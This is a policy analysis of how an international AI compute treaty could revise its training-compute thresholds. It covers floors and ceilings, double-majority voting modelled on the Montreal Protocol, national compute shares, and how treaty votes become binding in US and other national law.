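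The EU's founding treaties limit the Commission's power by allowing legislators to delegate only "non-essential elements" of a law, a looser version of the Montreal Protocol's distinction between adjustments and amendments. Under Article 97 of the AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI*, the European Parliament or the Council of member states can withdraw the power at any time. The Commission must also consult experts from every member state before it acts. A global compute treaty would have no parliament or council to take the power back, so it would need firmer limits in its own text.

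Erben and colleagues, outside experts whose advice is not the Commission's position, describe how a regulator might use Article 51(3). They think the threshold should cover roughly the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they recommend raising it to 10^26 FLOP because the current figure covers too many older ones. The regulator would decide how many models it could assess properly, choose a threshold that captured about that many, and then allow for growth until the next review. Erben and colleagues estimate that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, so a threshold that has to last six months would need to be about twice as high as one for immediate use.

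The regulator would also check whether models above the threshold proved risky, and raise the threshold if they consistently did not. Lowering it would be a "last resort", because a lower number would also cover many older models. If a model below the threshold caused concern, the Commission could designate it individually instead. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the criteria include the cost, duration and energy use of training, as well as test results.

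Erben and colleagues considered fixed reviews and a formula, such as one-tenth of the largest known training run, but tentatively favoured continuous assessment by a permanent expert body. A formula would be attractive in a treaty because the parties would only need to agree on it once. But the leading developer could raise the threshold for everyone by announcing a larger run. The formula would also make no sense for a ban on runs above the threshold. Lawful runs could not exceed the current threshold, so a formula that used only recent lawful runs would cut it at least tenfold at every update.

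The framework is much better suited to reporting than to a ban. A regulator with limited staff can sensibly concentrate on the 20 largest models, but a treaty meant to prevent dangerous training also has to cover the fiftieth-largest if that model becomes dangerous too. This is especially true if the treaty has no equivalent of the Commission's power to designate models individually.

### A floor and a ceiling

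Article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol sets no minimum for adjusted limits, and the parties have chosen to reduce many of them to zero. That was acceptable because the Protocol's preamble named elimination as the goal. A compute threshold of zero would cover even spam filters, which governments ratifying a treaty on advanced AI are unlikely to intend.

The practical case for a floor is that inspectors would struggle to find small hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Between hundreds of thousands and millions of the rest have no known owner. If a few hundred chips were enough to break a ban, the ban would mostly restrain governments and developers that intended to comply anyway.

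A floor also has a drawback, because better algorithms could make dangerous training possible below it, and the parties would then have to wait for an amendment. They could reduce this risk by setting the floor well below the starting threshold and limiting the size of each change. With a floor of 10^24, a starting threshold of 10^25 and a maximum change of threefold per vote, they would need three votes to reach the floor. Each government would have time to see the effects of one cut before the next. If algorithms improved faster than these votes could lower the threshold, the limit on each change could become dangerous, so an emergency exception may be worth including.

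A ceiling on the threshold protects governments that joined because they wanted the restrictions. Without one, a sufficient majority could raise the threshold to 10^30 FLOP and effectively repeal the rule.

The article on training in the If Anyone Builds It draft treaty sets no minimum or maximum for the thresholds. It lets the treaty's technical staff change them through a process in another article, while exemptions for uses such as medical technology need a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council. The draft also repeats the 10^24 FLOP figure in its clauses on bans, reports and exemptions. If the staff lowered the ban threshold to 10^23 FLOP without correcting the other clauses, one paragraph would ban a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP and the next would only require a report on it.

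### Drafting checklist

The figures below are invented, for a treaty that starts with a reporting threshold of 10^25 FLOP and a ban above 10^27.

- Put every threshold and weight in one annex, and refer to them by name elsewhere.
- Let a vote change only the numbers and weights in that annex. Require an amendment to add a new measure, make a consequence more severe or change the permitted ranges.
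- Keep the reporting threshold between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, and the ban threshold between 3 × 10^26 and 3 × 10^27.
- Limit each vote to a threefold change and allow one change a year, with a narrowly defined emergency exception.
- Apply the floor and ceiling to the threshold divided by the weight of each operation, so that the parties can't use the weights to get around them.
- Count unlisted operations and number formats at full weight until the parties vote on them. If the experts give a range for a weight, use the highest value.
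- List the activities that count as training, including work a model does to generate its own training material. Add other activities by amendment.
- Let technical staff choose methods of measurement, but require them to publish each method before it applies.
- Require the same notice and majority for an exemption from a threshold as for raising it.
- Specify whether a lower threshold applies to existing models and to training runs already under way.

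## Choosing the majority

After limiting what a vote may change, a drafter still has to decide whose votes are needed. Under the Montreal Protocol, an adjustment has always needed two-thirds of the parties voting. Those parties could be countries that hardly use the chemical in question, so the Protocol has always set an extra condition. In 1987 this condition depended on how much the supporters consumed, but since the London Amendment it has depended on which group of countries they belong to.

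### The formulas of 1987 and 1990

Under the original text, the parties voting for an adjustment had to represent at least half of all the parties' consumption of controlled substances. The London Amendment, reproduced in UNEP's *Annex II* (1990), replaced this requirement with majorities of both the Article 5 parties voting and the other parties voting.

The biggest consumers lost the most voting power in the change. Under the 1987 formula, two countries that together accounted for 55 per cent of consumption could block any adjustment, even if every other party voted for it. Under the London formula, each would have one vote among the developed countries, the same as a smaller consumer such as Norway.

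The London formula gave developing countries more influence over adjustments. If 30 developed and 30 developing countries voted, an adjustment would need 40 votes. If the developed countries used 85 per cent of the chemicals, they could pass it under the 1987 formula with the support of ten developing countries, but under the London formula they would need 16.

The amendment does not explain the new formula, but its other provisions suggest a reason. It also created the Multilateral Fund and let a developing country notify the other parties if it had received too little money or technology to comply. China and India were still outside the Protocol in June 1990 and wanted both before they joined. A formula based on current consumption would have given them little say over a treaty that limited their future consumption. The double majority was presumably one of the concessions made to bring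 them in.

The consumption test would also have worked less well over time. As developed countries phased out CFCs, developing countries accounted for a growing share of the remaining use, so they would have gained voting power. Eventually, the last countries using a chemical could have blocked a proposal to end its use sooner.

The London Amendment changed the voting rule, but it bound only the states that had ratified it. When the parties met in Copenhagen in November 1992, some were under the London formula and others presumably still under the 1987 one. The parties never had to deal with this problem, but a contested vote would have led to a dispute over how to count it. In a compute treaty, a new voting rule should take effect only once every party has accepted it.

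### What it takes to pass or block an adjustment

If 110 Article 5 parties and 40 others vote, a decision under UNEP's text of the current Article 2(9) needs 100 votes, including at least 56 from the Article 5 parties and 21 from the others.

| Article 5 parties in favour (of 110) | Others in favour (of 40) | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 21 | 101 | Passes |
| 110 | 20 | 130 | Fails, because 20 of 40 is not a majority |
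| 60 | 40 | 100 | Passes |
| 59 | 40 | 99 | Fails, one vote short of two-thirds |

Twenty developed countries, or 13 per cent of those voting, can therefore block a decision that the other 130 parties support. Developing countries need 51 votes to block a decision on their own.

The requirement of 56 developing countries makes no difference at this attendance, because even if all 40 developed countries vote in favour, a proposal needs 60 developing countries to reach 100 votes. The developing-country majority matters only when the number of developed countries voting is more than half the number of developing countries voting, as in the meeting of 30 and 30. Developing countries now make up about three-quarters of the parties, so the two-thirds rule already protects them, and in practice the double majority protects the developed countries.

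Requiring a majority of developed countries gives the EU a lot of power. The Vienna Convention lets the EU cast its member states' votes, and all 27 members are in the developed group of 40. Voting together, they could block any adjustment, or supply the developed-country majority over the objections of the United States, Japan and Russia. Anyone designing groups for a compute treaty should check whether an existing bloc would control one of them.

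Turnout also matters because the formula counts only parties "present and voting", which under the usual definition excludes those that abstain. If ten of the 40 developed countries abstained, 15 of the remaining 30 would be enough to block.

### Have the parties ever voted?

There is no sign that an adjustment has ever gone to a vote. The best evidence is the remark by the Protocol's Executive Secretary in July 2026 that a vote on a committee seat would be the first under the Protocol. Sentient Media, a news site, says the Protocol "didn't vote on anything until 2016", but the date is probably a mistake, since the parties adopted that year's Kigali Amendment by consensus. By either account, there was no vote in the first six rounds of adjustments, and the Executive Secretary's remark also covers the later round in Quito.

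In *The New International Law Makers?*, Wiersema discusses treaty conferences whose decisions need neither every state's consent nor an opt-out for dissenters. She calls this activity "consensus-based", even though the rules allow some form of majority vote if consensus fails.

One explanation is that the possibility of a vote makes consensus easier to reach. Consensus means that no party formally objects, so a government that expects to lose a vote can quietly drop its objection in return for a concession. "The only reason consensus works is because there is a threat of a vote," Melissa Blue Sky, a lawyer at the Center for International Environmental Law, told Sentient Media. The same article names the Stockholm Convention, which covers toxic chemicals such as pesticides, as another treaty whose parties can vote but rarely do.

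The climate talks provide some support for this. According to Carbon Brief's *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations*, oil exporters went into the first climate conference determined to require consensus for adopting a protocol. Small island states and Germany had already submitted drafts with binding targets. The oil exporters evidently thought a voting rule could hurt them even if parties rarely used it. But the climate treaties have also moved slowly for many other reasons, including that fossil fuels are much harder to replace than refrigerants.

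The other explanation is that nobody takes the threat of a vote very seriously, because the parties have repeatedly accepted deadlock instead of voting. When they couldn't agree on exemptions for methyl bromide in 2003, they called an extraordinary meeting for the following March, a step that *Summary report, 12–16 November 2012* (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2012) describes as unprecedented. In 2014, India, Pakistan and other countries refused to agree even to a formal contact group on HFCs (Sawant, *Montreal Protocol*, 2014).

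Those disputes concerned exemptions and an amendment. A closer case is Canada's 2006 proposal to adjust the rules on production for developing countries' basic domestic needs. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that the meeting ended without a decision on the proposal, and it mentioned no vote. That doesn't prove much, since Canada may not have had two-thirds of the parties behind it.

Each explanation is probably right about different opponents. A government that is nearly alone can see that it would lose, so the threat of a vote should work on it. The threat shouldn't work on 20 developed countries acting together, because they would win. The record can't confirm this, since governments that give way under pressure rarely announce it. For compute, the most likely opponents are the countries with the most chips, so it would be unwise to assume that an unused voting power will produce the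 same agreement.

The parties have never used the voting rule in Article 2(9), so they also haven't had to fill its gaps. For example, it doesn't specify who determines that the parties have exhausted all efforts at consensus. A compute clause could let any ten parties demand a vote once negotiations on a circulated proposal have lasted, say, 30 days. It should also define abstention and state how a bloc like the EU votes.

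### National shares of AI compute

To apply the 1987 formula to compute, the parties would first have to measure each country's capacity, and the result depends heavily on the method. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and domestic production data to estimate where chips have ended up since 2022. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* groups its estimates by the company that owns the chips, wherever they are. Epoch AI has also totalled the performance of large clusters in each country. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts data centres and finds 5,427 in the United States, which Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds* puts at 45 per cent of the world total.

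| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Compute acquired since 2022, by location | 72% | About 10% |
| Performance of large clusters, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% |
| Compute by owner, end of 2025 | 71% for five American companies alone | Just over 5% |
| Number of data centres | 45% | Under 4.5% |

The last figure for China follows from Stanford HAI's finding that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as any other country.

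Estimates of China's compute are especially uncertain. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese cluster data as a lower bound, because outsiders can verify only some of the systems. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that the country's total equals the computing power of 2.8 million H100 chips, but claims to be accurate only to within an order of magnitude. China also has many weaker chips. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's figures, puts China's share at 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 per cent of the compute.

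A chip's location doesn't show who uses it, either. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that customers can rent many systems remotely. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that about a fifth of China's compute supply in November 2026 came from such access. If votes were weighted by chip location, that capacity would give more weight to the countries hosting the machines, such as those in Southeast Asia.

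### Voting by capacity

Under a compute version of the 1987 formula, a proposal would need the support of two-thirds of the parties voting, and those supporters would have to host at least half of the world's AI compute. The United States could block any proposal because it hosts 72 per cent, leaving only 28 per cent for the other countries together. It couldn't pass a proposal alone, since it would still need two-thirds of the parties. China couldn't use the compute requirement to block a proposal even if every country except the United States joined it, although a proposal with so many opponents would fail to get two-thirds of the votes anyway.

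Changing the required share doesn't help much. Any requirement above 28 per cent gives the United States a veto. China gets one only if the requirement is above about 90 per cent, and at that level several smaller countries could together block a decision too. If the parties counted data centres instead, the United States would have 45 per cent and no veto of its own. But a small server hall would then count as much as a gigawatt site, and a government could increase its weight by splitting one large site into five.

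The American veto wouldn't depend on exact estimates. China would need more than five times the compute that Epoch estimates it has to bring the US share down to half, if other countries' capacity were unchanged. The veto also looks likely to last. 何 reports that the United States acquired 78 per cent of new compute in the first half of 2026. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 China will own about 15 per cent of the world's compute, Europe 5 per cent and other countries outside the United States 11 per cent, which leaves 69 per cent for the United States.

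The case for capacity voting is that the countries with the chips have to carry out the decision. If the parties lowered a ban threshold over American opposition, they would need the American government to enforce the new limit on most of the world's compute. Giving the United States a formal veto might be better than holding a vote that it ignores.

But a country's share of world compute is a poor guide to whether it could break a ban. Ten thousand H100s could reach 10^25 FLOP in about a month, and ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute is 280 times that many. A country with 10 per cent of the world's compute, or even 1 per cent, could train a forbidden model, so its cooperation matters much more than its share of a capacity-weighted vote would suggest.

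Weighting votes by compute would also affect how governments report their chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (plausible range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. China would have to declare those chips to get votes for them. That might encourage disclosure, but it would also encourage governments to exaggerate, so inspectors would have to verify that declared chips exist as well as look for hidden ones.

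The United States could also influence other countries' voting weights through its export controls. ChinaTalk describes an American rule of 16 November 2026 that requires suppliers to have a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. If votes were weighted by compute capacity, refusing a licence would leave the intended host country with less weight than it would have had with the chips.

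### Groups for a double majority

The Montreal Protocol's division of countries into developed and developing is poorly suited to compute. Most developed countries have little AI compute, while China, which the Protocol classes as a developing country (an Article 5 party), has more than any of them except the United States. If decisions required a majority of developed countries, the EU's members could decide for that group even though the United States has almost all of its compute.

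The most obvious alternative is to separate the countries that host large amounts of compute from those that mostly use it. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026) reports that people in nearly 150 countries use AI, while the United States and China control most of the infrastructure. Each host's power would depend on how many countries were in the host group.

| Condition added to two-thirds of the votes | Can the US block alone? | Can China block alone? |
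|---|---|---|
| Supporters host at least 50% of compute | Yes | No |
| Majority of a group containing only the US and China | Yes | Yes |
| Majority of all countries hosting at least 1% of compute | No | No |

A group containing only the United States and China would give both a veto, because a majority of two is two. With a 1 per cent entry requirement, the group could have at most 20 members: the United States, China and up to 18 countries sharing the remaining 18 per cent. A majority would then be eleven, so eleven of the smaller members, which might together host as little as 11 per cent of the world's compute, could approve a limit that both the United States and China opposed.

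In the EU's Council, a minority normally needs at least four countries to block a law, so the three largest can't do it by themselves. As a similar compromise, a compute treaty could keep the 50 per cent capacity test but require at least three countries to vote against a proposal before the test could defeat it. The United States would then have to persuade two other countries. That should not be hard for a government with many allies, but it would have to justify its objection to them.

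Requiring a separate majority of the non-hosting countries would matter mainly in the treaty's early years. If 20 hosts and 130 other countries voted, a proposal would need 100 votes, so at least 80 would have to come from the other countries, which is already more than half of them. In a founding club of 20 hosts and 20 others, a proposal would need only 27 votes, and the hosts could get the seven they lacked from their closest partners. With the separate majority, they would need 11. Countries that expect to be affected by models trained elsewhere would have good reason to insist on this rule from the start, whether they feared a looser limit or a stricter one that kept them from catching up.

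If Anyone Builds It's *Article XIV*, by contrast, lets the draft treaty's technical staff change definitions and methods, including those for training limits, with the approval of a simple majority of the Executive Council. Governments outside the council have no vote on these changes. Yet any single party can block an amendment to the main text, and even one the council recommends fails if a party rejects it within 90 days. A few council members could therefore approve a change to the ban threshold, and one small state could prevent a correction to the voting rules.

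The best majority rule for a compute treaty probably depends on whether crossing the threshold triggers a ban or a reporting duty. For a ban, the most realistic rule would be two-thirds of all votes, including those of both the US and China. This would make changes slow and perhaps rare, but if either country rejected a ban, the other would have little reason to keep to it. A reporting threshold is a much smaller burden on an outvoted government, so a majority of all hosts with at least 1 per cent of compute should be enough. The treaty would need to fix the list of hosts on the day the secretariat circulates a proposal, because otherwise a government that reached 1 per cent during the talks could change the majority required.

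## Binding states that voted no, and changing national law

Article 2(9)(d) of the Montreal Protocol makes an adjustment "binding on all Parties", including any that voted against it. The obligation is between governments, so in most countries a company doesn't have to obey the new limit until the government has changed national law.

### Who "all Parties" are

An adjustment changes an existing limit, so it can bind only states that have accepted that limit. Clause (a) covers "controlled substances", which for a state that has ratified only the original 1987 Protocol are the CFCs and halons in Annex A.

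The Copenhagen adjustments of 1992 worked this way. The earlier deadlines for the original CFCs and halons bound every party. The earlier deadlines for carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform and the other CFCs in Annex B bound only parties to the London Amendment, which had added those chemicals. The Ozone Secretariat's 1993 handbook reports that 65 parties had ratified the amendment by 31 July 1993. A ratification takes ninety days to have effect, so any later ones could not have counted by 22 September, when the adjustments entered into force. The Annex B changes therefore bound at most 65 parties on that date.

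Official documents often omit this distinction. The handbook calls the Copenhagen adjustments "binding on all Parties" without qualification. The depositary's notice of the 1995 adjustments, which the Marine Mammal Commission reprints, used similar words for a package that included HCFC limits, although only parties to the Copenhagen Amendment had accepted any such limits. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2002) counted 183 parties to the Protocol and 141 to the Copenhagen Amendment, so adjustments on HCFCs or methyl bromide did not bind the other 42.

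Every party has since ratified those older amendments, but the same problem would arise if the parties adjusted the HFC limits, because some have not ratified the Kigali Amendment. Article 2(9) counts the votes of "Parties present and voting" and doesn't specify whether a state that hasn't ratified an amendment may vote on limits that won't bind it. A compute treaty should let only the states that have accepted a threshold vote on changing it.

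### The 1997 adjustments and the United States

The 1997 adjustments moved the methyl bromide phase-out to 2005. The Marine Mammal Commission's compendium of environmental treaties lists them as entering into force on 5 June 1998, but "not in force for the United States". If that were correct, the United States would have escaped an adjustment, which Article 2(9) doesn't allow any party to do.

The entry is almost certainly a mistake. The United States was already a party to the Copenhagen Amendment, so it had a methyl bromide limit that the vote could change. Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith, in *Executive Agreements Database, Background Statement Concerning the Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*, list the 1997 adjustments as an American executive agreement (one the President makes without a Senate vote) that entered into force on the same date. They have an equivalent entry for the Copenhagen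 adjustments, and the International Environmental Agreements Database Project's *MEA Membership actions by United States* includes the Quito adjustments.

The compendium probably confused the adjustments with an amendment from the same meeting, because the depositary announced both in one notice. Governments had negotiated the amendment through UNEP, and the compendium lists it as "not in force". The United States had not ratified it. In the White House's *1997 Amendment to Montreal Protocol* (1999), President Clinton asked the Senate to approve the amendment but made no such request for the adjustments. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee made a similar mistake when it credited the London and Copenhagen Amendments with CFC deadlines that the parties had set by adjustment.

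### What an outvoted state can do

Article 2 has no objection procedure, unlike the Vienna Convention's rule for technical annexes, and the Protocol doesn't allow reservations. A state that loses a vote can comply, exceed the limit, or leave the Protocol.

Some provisions of the Montreal Protocol make it easier to comply. Under Article 2(5), in UNEP's text, one party can transfer part of its production allowance to another if their combined production stays within the combined limit. EU members can also pool their consumption. An outvoted government might therefore be able to ease the burden on a struggling factory without breaking the rules. A compute threshold that applies to each model doesn't allow this, because a permitted training run in one country can't offset a forbidden one in another.

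If a party misses a limit, the other parties usually try to help first. Another party, the secretariat or the state itself can bring the case to the Implementation Committee, which consists of ten parties elected by the rest. The committee looks for an amicable solution and reports to the Meeting of the Parties, which can offer money and technical help, issue a caution, or suspend some of the state's treaty rights, including trading rights. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the International Treaties for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2003) credits the committee with guiding several developing countries back towards compliance.

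Russia was a harder case. In 1995 it told the other parties that it would miss the 1996 CFC deadline, which the Copenhagen adjustment had set. The parties restricted its exports, and foreign donors later paid to close its CFC factories. But Russia lacked the means to comply on time, and the parties have never had to deal with a state that could comply but refused because it had lost a vote. A government that broke a compute ban for military advantage would be much more like such a state than like Russia, and technical assistance wouldn't persuade it to comply.

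A state can also withdraw from the Protocol, though none ever has. It can notify the depositary once four years have passed since it took on the first CFC limits, and withdrawal takes effect a year later. An adjustment normally enters into force seven to ten months after its adoption, so a state that gave notice the day after losing a vote would still be bound by the adjustment for a few months. It would also have to leave the whole Protocol to escape one deadline, and the remaining parties would have to stop trading controlled substances with it.

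### From an adjustment to American law

American presidents have not asked the Senate to approve adjustments. In a message published by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1991), President Bush asked the Senate to consent to the London Amendment but sent it the London adjustments only for information, describing the adjustments as the product of a "tacit amendment procedure". The Senate Foreign Relations Committee accepted that the 1995 adjustments had not needed a Senate vote.

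However, the committee disliked one of those changes, which set 2015 as the baseline for developing countries' HCFC limits. It had a chance to object in 2002, because the Beijing Amendment, which extended the same baseline to production, needed the Senate's approval. The committee warned of "unwarranted increases" and asked negotiators not to repeat the practice.

An adjustment reaches American companies through the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. Congress defined the Montreal Protocol in that law to include "adjustments adopted by the Parties" and amendments that have entered into force. Under section 606, EPA must issue a faster phase-out schedule, after giving the public a chance to comment, if the parties modify the Protocol to include one. The same duty applies if EPA finds that the science may require a faster schedule or that substitutes make one practicable.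 If the Act and the Protocol conflict, the stricter provision applies under section 614(b).

EPA has used the Act to speed up the American phase-out. The Act set an end date of 2000 for CFCs. After the parties agreed at Copenhagen to move the date to 1996, EPA adopted a matching rule in December 1993, less than a month before the first new CFC limit applied. The 2007 adjustment lowered developed countries' HCFC limit starting in January 2010. EPA finished the corresponding rule in December 2009, more than two years after the adjustment and just before the new limit applied.

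Section 606 sets no deadline for following an adjustment unless someone files a petition. EPA then has 180 days to grant or deny the petition, and a year after granting it to issue the regulations. That adds up to about eighteen months, whereas an adjustment normally takes effect six months after the depositary's notice.

Congress treated methyl bromide differently. In 1998, as the Congressional Research Service notes, it amended the Act to reflect newer commitments under the Protocol. The new section 604(h) required EPA to end methyl bromide production on a schedule in line with the Protocol as it stood on 21 October 1998, and no stricter. The American schedule therefore included the 1997 adjustment but would not automatically follow a later one. If the parties had brought the phase-out forward again, section 606 would have required EPA to speed up the American schedule, which section 604(h)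 would have prohibited. The parties never did, so the conflict never arose.

### NRDC v. EPA

The main American case on decisions under the Protocol is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, decided in 2006 by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) is an environmental group.

The case concerned exemptions from the 2005 ban on methyl bromide. The ban allows production for uses the parties agree are "critical". In March 2004, the parties approved 8,942 tonnes for sixteen kinds of use in the United States. They allowed 7,659 tonnes of new production and consumption and expected the other 1,283 tonnes to come from existing stocks. They also said governments should take available stocks into account and minimise use wherever feasible.

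EPA then authorised the full 7,659 tonnes without reducing the amount to reflect the remaining stocks, which appeared to be at least as large as the whole American allocation. It also let non-critical users draw on those stocks. NRDC sued, arguing that EPA had violated the conditions in the parties' decisions and therefore the Clean Air Act.

The court ruled for EPA. It held that the parties' decisions "are not 'law' within the meaning of the Clean Air Act" and that federal courts can't enforce them. The Protocol provided only that the parties would agree on critical uses, which the judges called an "agreement to agree", and it contained none of the conditions NRDC relied on. The judges compared the decisions to a speed limit of 45 miles per hour that members of a fuel-saving treaty agreed on later, which nobody would think had changed American traffic law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Delegation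 to International Treaty Organizations* explains that EPA's rule would therefore have stood even if its exemptions were broader than the parties had allowed.

The D.C. Circuit did not decide whether adjustments are law. Both sides agreed that the disputed decisions were not adjustments, and the court noted that Congress had included adjustments in its definition of the Protocol. Judge Edwards, who agreed with the result, stressed that the holding was "precise and limited". The opinion relied on the 2005 ban, which came from the 1997 round of adjustments, but this is only weak evidence that courts would enforce adjustments in general, because Congress had separately told EPA to follow that schedule.

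The parties' behaviour also influenced the court. They met to approve the 2006 exemptions after EPA's rule had taken effect, but didn't criticise the United States or start the non-compliance procedure. The judges took this as a sign that the parties expected to enforce their decisions through negotiation.

Suppose the parties to a compute treaty exempt a medical model from a ban, on condition that the developer keeps it in a secure facility. After NRDC v. EPA, an American court might not enforce that condition unless Congress had told a regulator to impose it. The safest approach would be to put the standard conditions for exemptions in the treaty itself and require national laws to apply them.

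Enforcement through the courts would also require someone with the right to sue. The D.C. Circuit first dismissed NRDC's case because it thought the risk to the group's members was trivial. It reversed itself after new evidence suggested that two to four of NRDC's nearly half a million members would develop cancer. A group challenging a permit for a large training run would struggle to produce a comparable estimate of harm to its members, so enforcement would depend much more on the regulator.

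### The objection to lawmaking by international vote

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws and requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve treaties. The D.C. Circuit warned that enforcing the parties' decisions as law could mean that Congress had delegated lawmaking to an international body, or allowed treaty changes without the President's signature and the Senate's consent. *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, noted that this part of the opinion had attracted particular interest. A case note on Cambridge Core, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency. 464 F.3d 1* (2017), describes the court's warning as dicta, which are not part of the holding and don't bind later courts.

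The objection seems at least as strong for adjustments. A critical-use decision only lets a government permit something, while an adjustment can require it to ban something. And if the other parties outvoted the United States, its obligations would change without any American official's agreement, so it would be odd to call the change an executive agreement.

One reply is that the Senate agreed to the procedure in advance. Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 467* records that the Senate approved the Protocol, with the adjustment clause in the text, by 83 votes to 0 in March 1988. The Senate approved the current voting formula in 1991 as part of the London Amendment. This reply works well for CFCs because senators knew which chemicals the parties could restrict. It would be less convincing for a compute treaty that let a vote move a threshold anywhere from zero to 10^30 FLOP, which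 is another reason to fix a range.

The other reply is that, under domestic law, foreign governments can't directly change what an American company may do. After an adjustment, a statute passed by Congress requires EPA to write a rule, and the agency has to consult the public. Congress can change that statute at any time. Judge Edwards quoted an earlier ruling that Congress "can denounce treaties if it sees fit", and American courts apply a later statute over an earlier treaty. This reply largely answers the worry about delegated lawmaking, but the United States would still owe the other parties a duty it had voted against. Only advance consent can justify that duty, so the two replies work best together.

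These are American arguments, and other constitutions divide the power differently. But any legislature asked to ratify a compute treaty will probably want to know which later changes will need its approval.

### Linking a national compute threshold to the treaty

Suppose a treaty and a national statute both require developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The parties then vote to lower the treaty threshold to 5 × 10^25. If the statute itself specifies 10^26 FLOP, a developer whose model used 7 × 10^25 still has no duty to report it, and the developer's government is in breach of the treaty for not requiring a report.

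| What the statute contains | Effect of a treaty vote on national law | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number, such as 10^26 | None until the legislature passes a new law | The legislature may be late or refuse |
| The treaty number as it stood on a fixed date | None | It looks linked to the treaty but isn't |
| The treaty number "as revised" | Changes on the day the treaty number does | Most exposed to the constitutional objection |
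| A duty on a regulator to adopt the revised number | Changes when the regulator issues a rule | Delay and lawsuits |
| A power for a regulator to adopt the revised number | Changes if the regulator chooses to act | The government can ignore the vote |

New legislation has the clearest democratic authority, but it brings back much of the delay that an adjustment procedure is meant to avoid. Some states might still insist on legislation for a ban threshold.

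A statute that refers to the treaty's compute threshold "as revised" is the fastest way to update national law. It suits countries whose constitutions allow it, especially if crossing the threshold only triggers a duty to report. It would be riskier if exceeding the threshold were a crime, since a developer could break the law by missing a notice from the UN. The government should at least have to publish each new threshold in its official journal before it can punish anyone for exceeding it.

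A regulator with a duty to follow the treaty is probably the best default. It is close to what section 606 does, but the compute version needs a deadline. It could also copy a useful detail from the Clean Air Act, whose definition of the Protocol covers adjustments from the day the parties adopt them. The regulator could then start consulting immediately, without waiting for the depositary. A clause might read:

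> "The regulator shall begin consultation within 14 days after the parties adopt a revised threshold, and shall issue a rule applying it no later than the day it enters into force."

The consultation should be about how to apply the new number, because the government is already committed to the number itself. The statute could also make the treaty number apply automatically if the regulator misses the deadline, though that would bring back some of the constitutional risk. The legislature could still block the rule by passing a law, and the government would then have to deal with the other parties to the treaty.

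A general power to change thresholds may not be enough to put a treaty vote into national law. The European Commission can revise the EU's 10^25 threshold to reflect the state of the art, but a treaty vote isn't necessarily evidence about it. If the EU joined a compute treaty, its legislators would be wise to add the treaty as a separate reason for changing the threshold.

The Clean Air Act's rule that the stricter provision prevails would also need care if the treaty and the statute counted operations differently. Suppose the treaty lowers its threshold to 5 × 10^25 FLOP but starts counting each 8-bit operation as a quarter, while the statute keeps 10^26 and counts all operations equally. The treaty would then cover a model trained entirely in 16-bit format from 5 × 10^25 operations, but one trained entirely in 8-bit format only from 2 × 10^26. The statute would cover both from 10^26, so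 the treaty would be stricter for the 16-bit model and the statute for the 8-bit model. National law should therefore adopt the treaty's threshold and counting rule together, or require developers to check each model against both complete rules.

### Would states accept no exit?

States might not need an individual right to object to a rule on reporting. An outvoted government would have to collect some extra forms from its developers, and it could protect sensitive details through confidentiality rules. A ban would be much harder to impose without that right, because a government might come to believe that obeying it would leave the country defenceless.

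Arms control treaties usually let a state withdraw in that situation. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the parties can change the list of controlled chemicals by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails, and the change binds every party, including those that voted against it. But a party may withdraw on ninety days' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States used a similar clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a Cold War agreement with the Soviet Union, after giving six months' notice.

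The length of notice would be especially important for compute. A million H100s, a little over a third of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's computing power, could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about 29 days. A state that gave ninety days' notice and started training when the period ended could therefore have a model at the highest of the proposed ban thresholds within four months of giving notice. A year's notice would give other states more time to negotiate or prepare, as long as inspectors could stay until the last day. Governments that feared being trapped in the agreement would push for the shorter period.

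A right to opt out of a single revision would be less drastic than withdrawal. The remaining parties could probably keep applying the revision if a country with few chips opted out, but if the United States or China did so to escape a lower ban threshold, the other would probably opt out too. The treaty could suspend the revision for everyone in that case, but this would in effect give each of them a veto, which it would be more honest to write into the voting rule.

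Some governments might instead want the treaty to include an exemption for military training runs. That would be worse than a withdrawal clause, because a state that withdraws has to warn the others first, whereas a state with a military exemption could train the same model in secret while still complying with the treaty.

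## Timing and direction: a worked revision of a compute threshold

A revised compute threshold can bind every party and still be out of date on the day it takes effect. The risk depends on how fast algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability. Central estimates of this reduction range from about threefold to sixtyfold a year, partly because researchers have measured different things.

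### How fast algorithms improve

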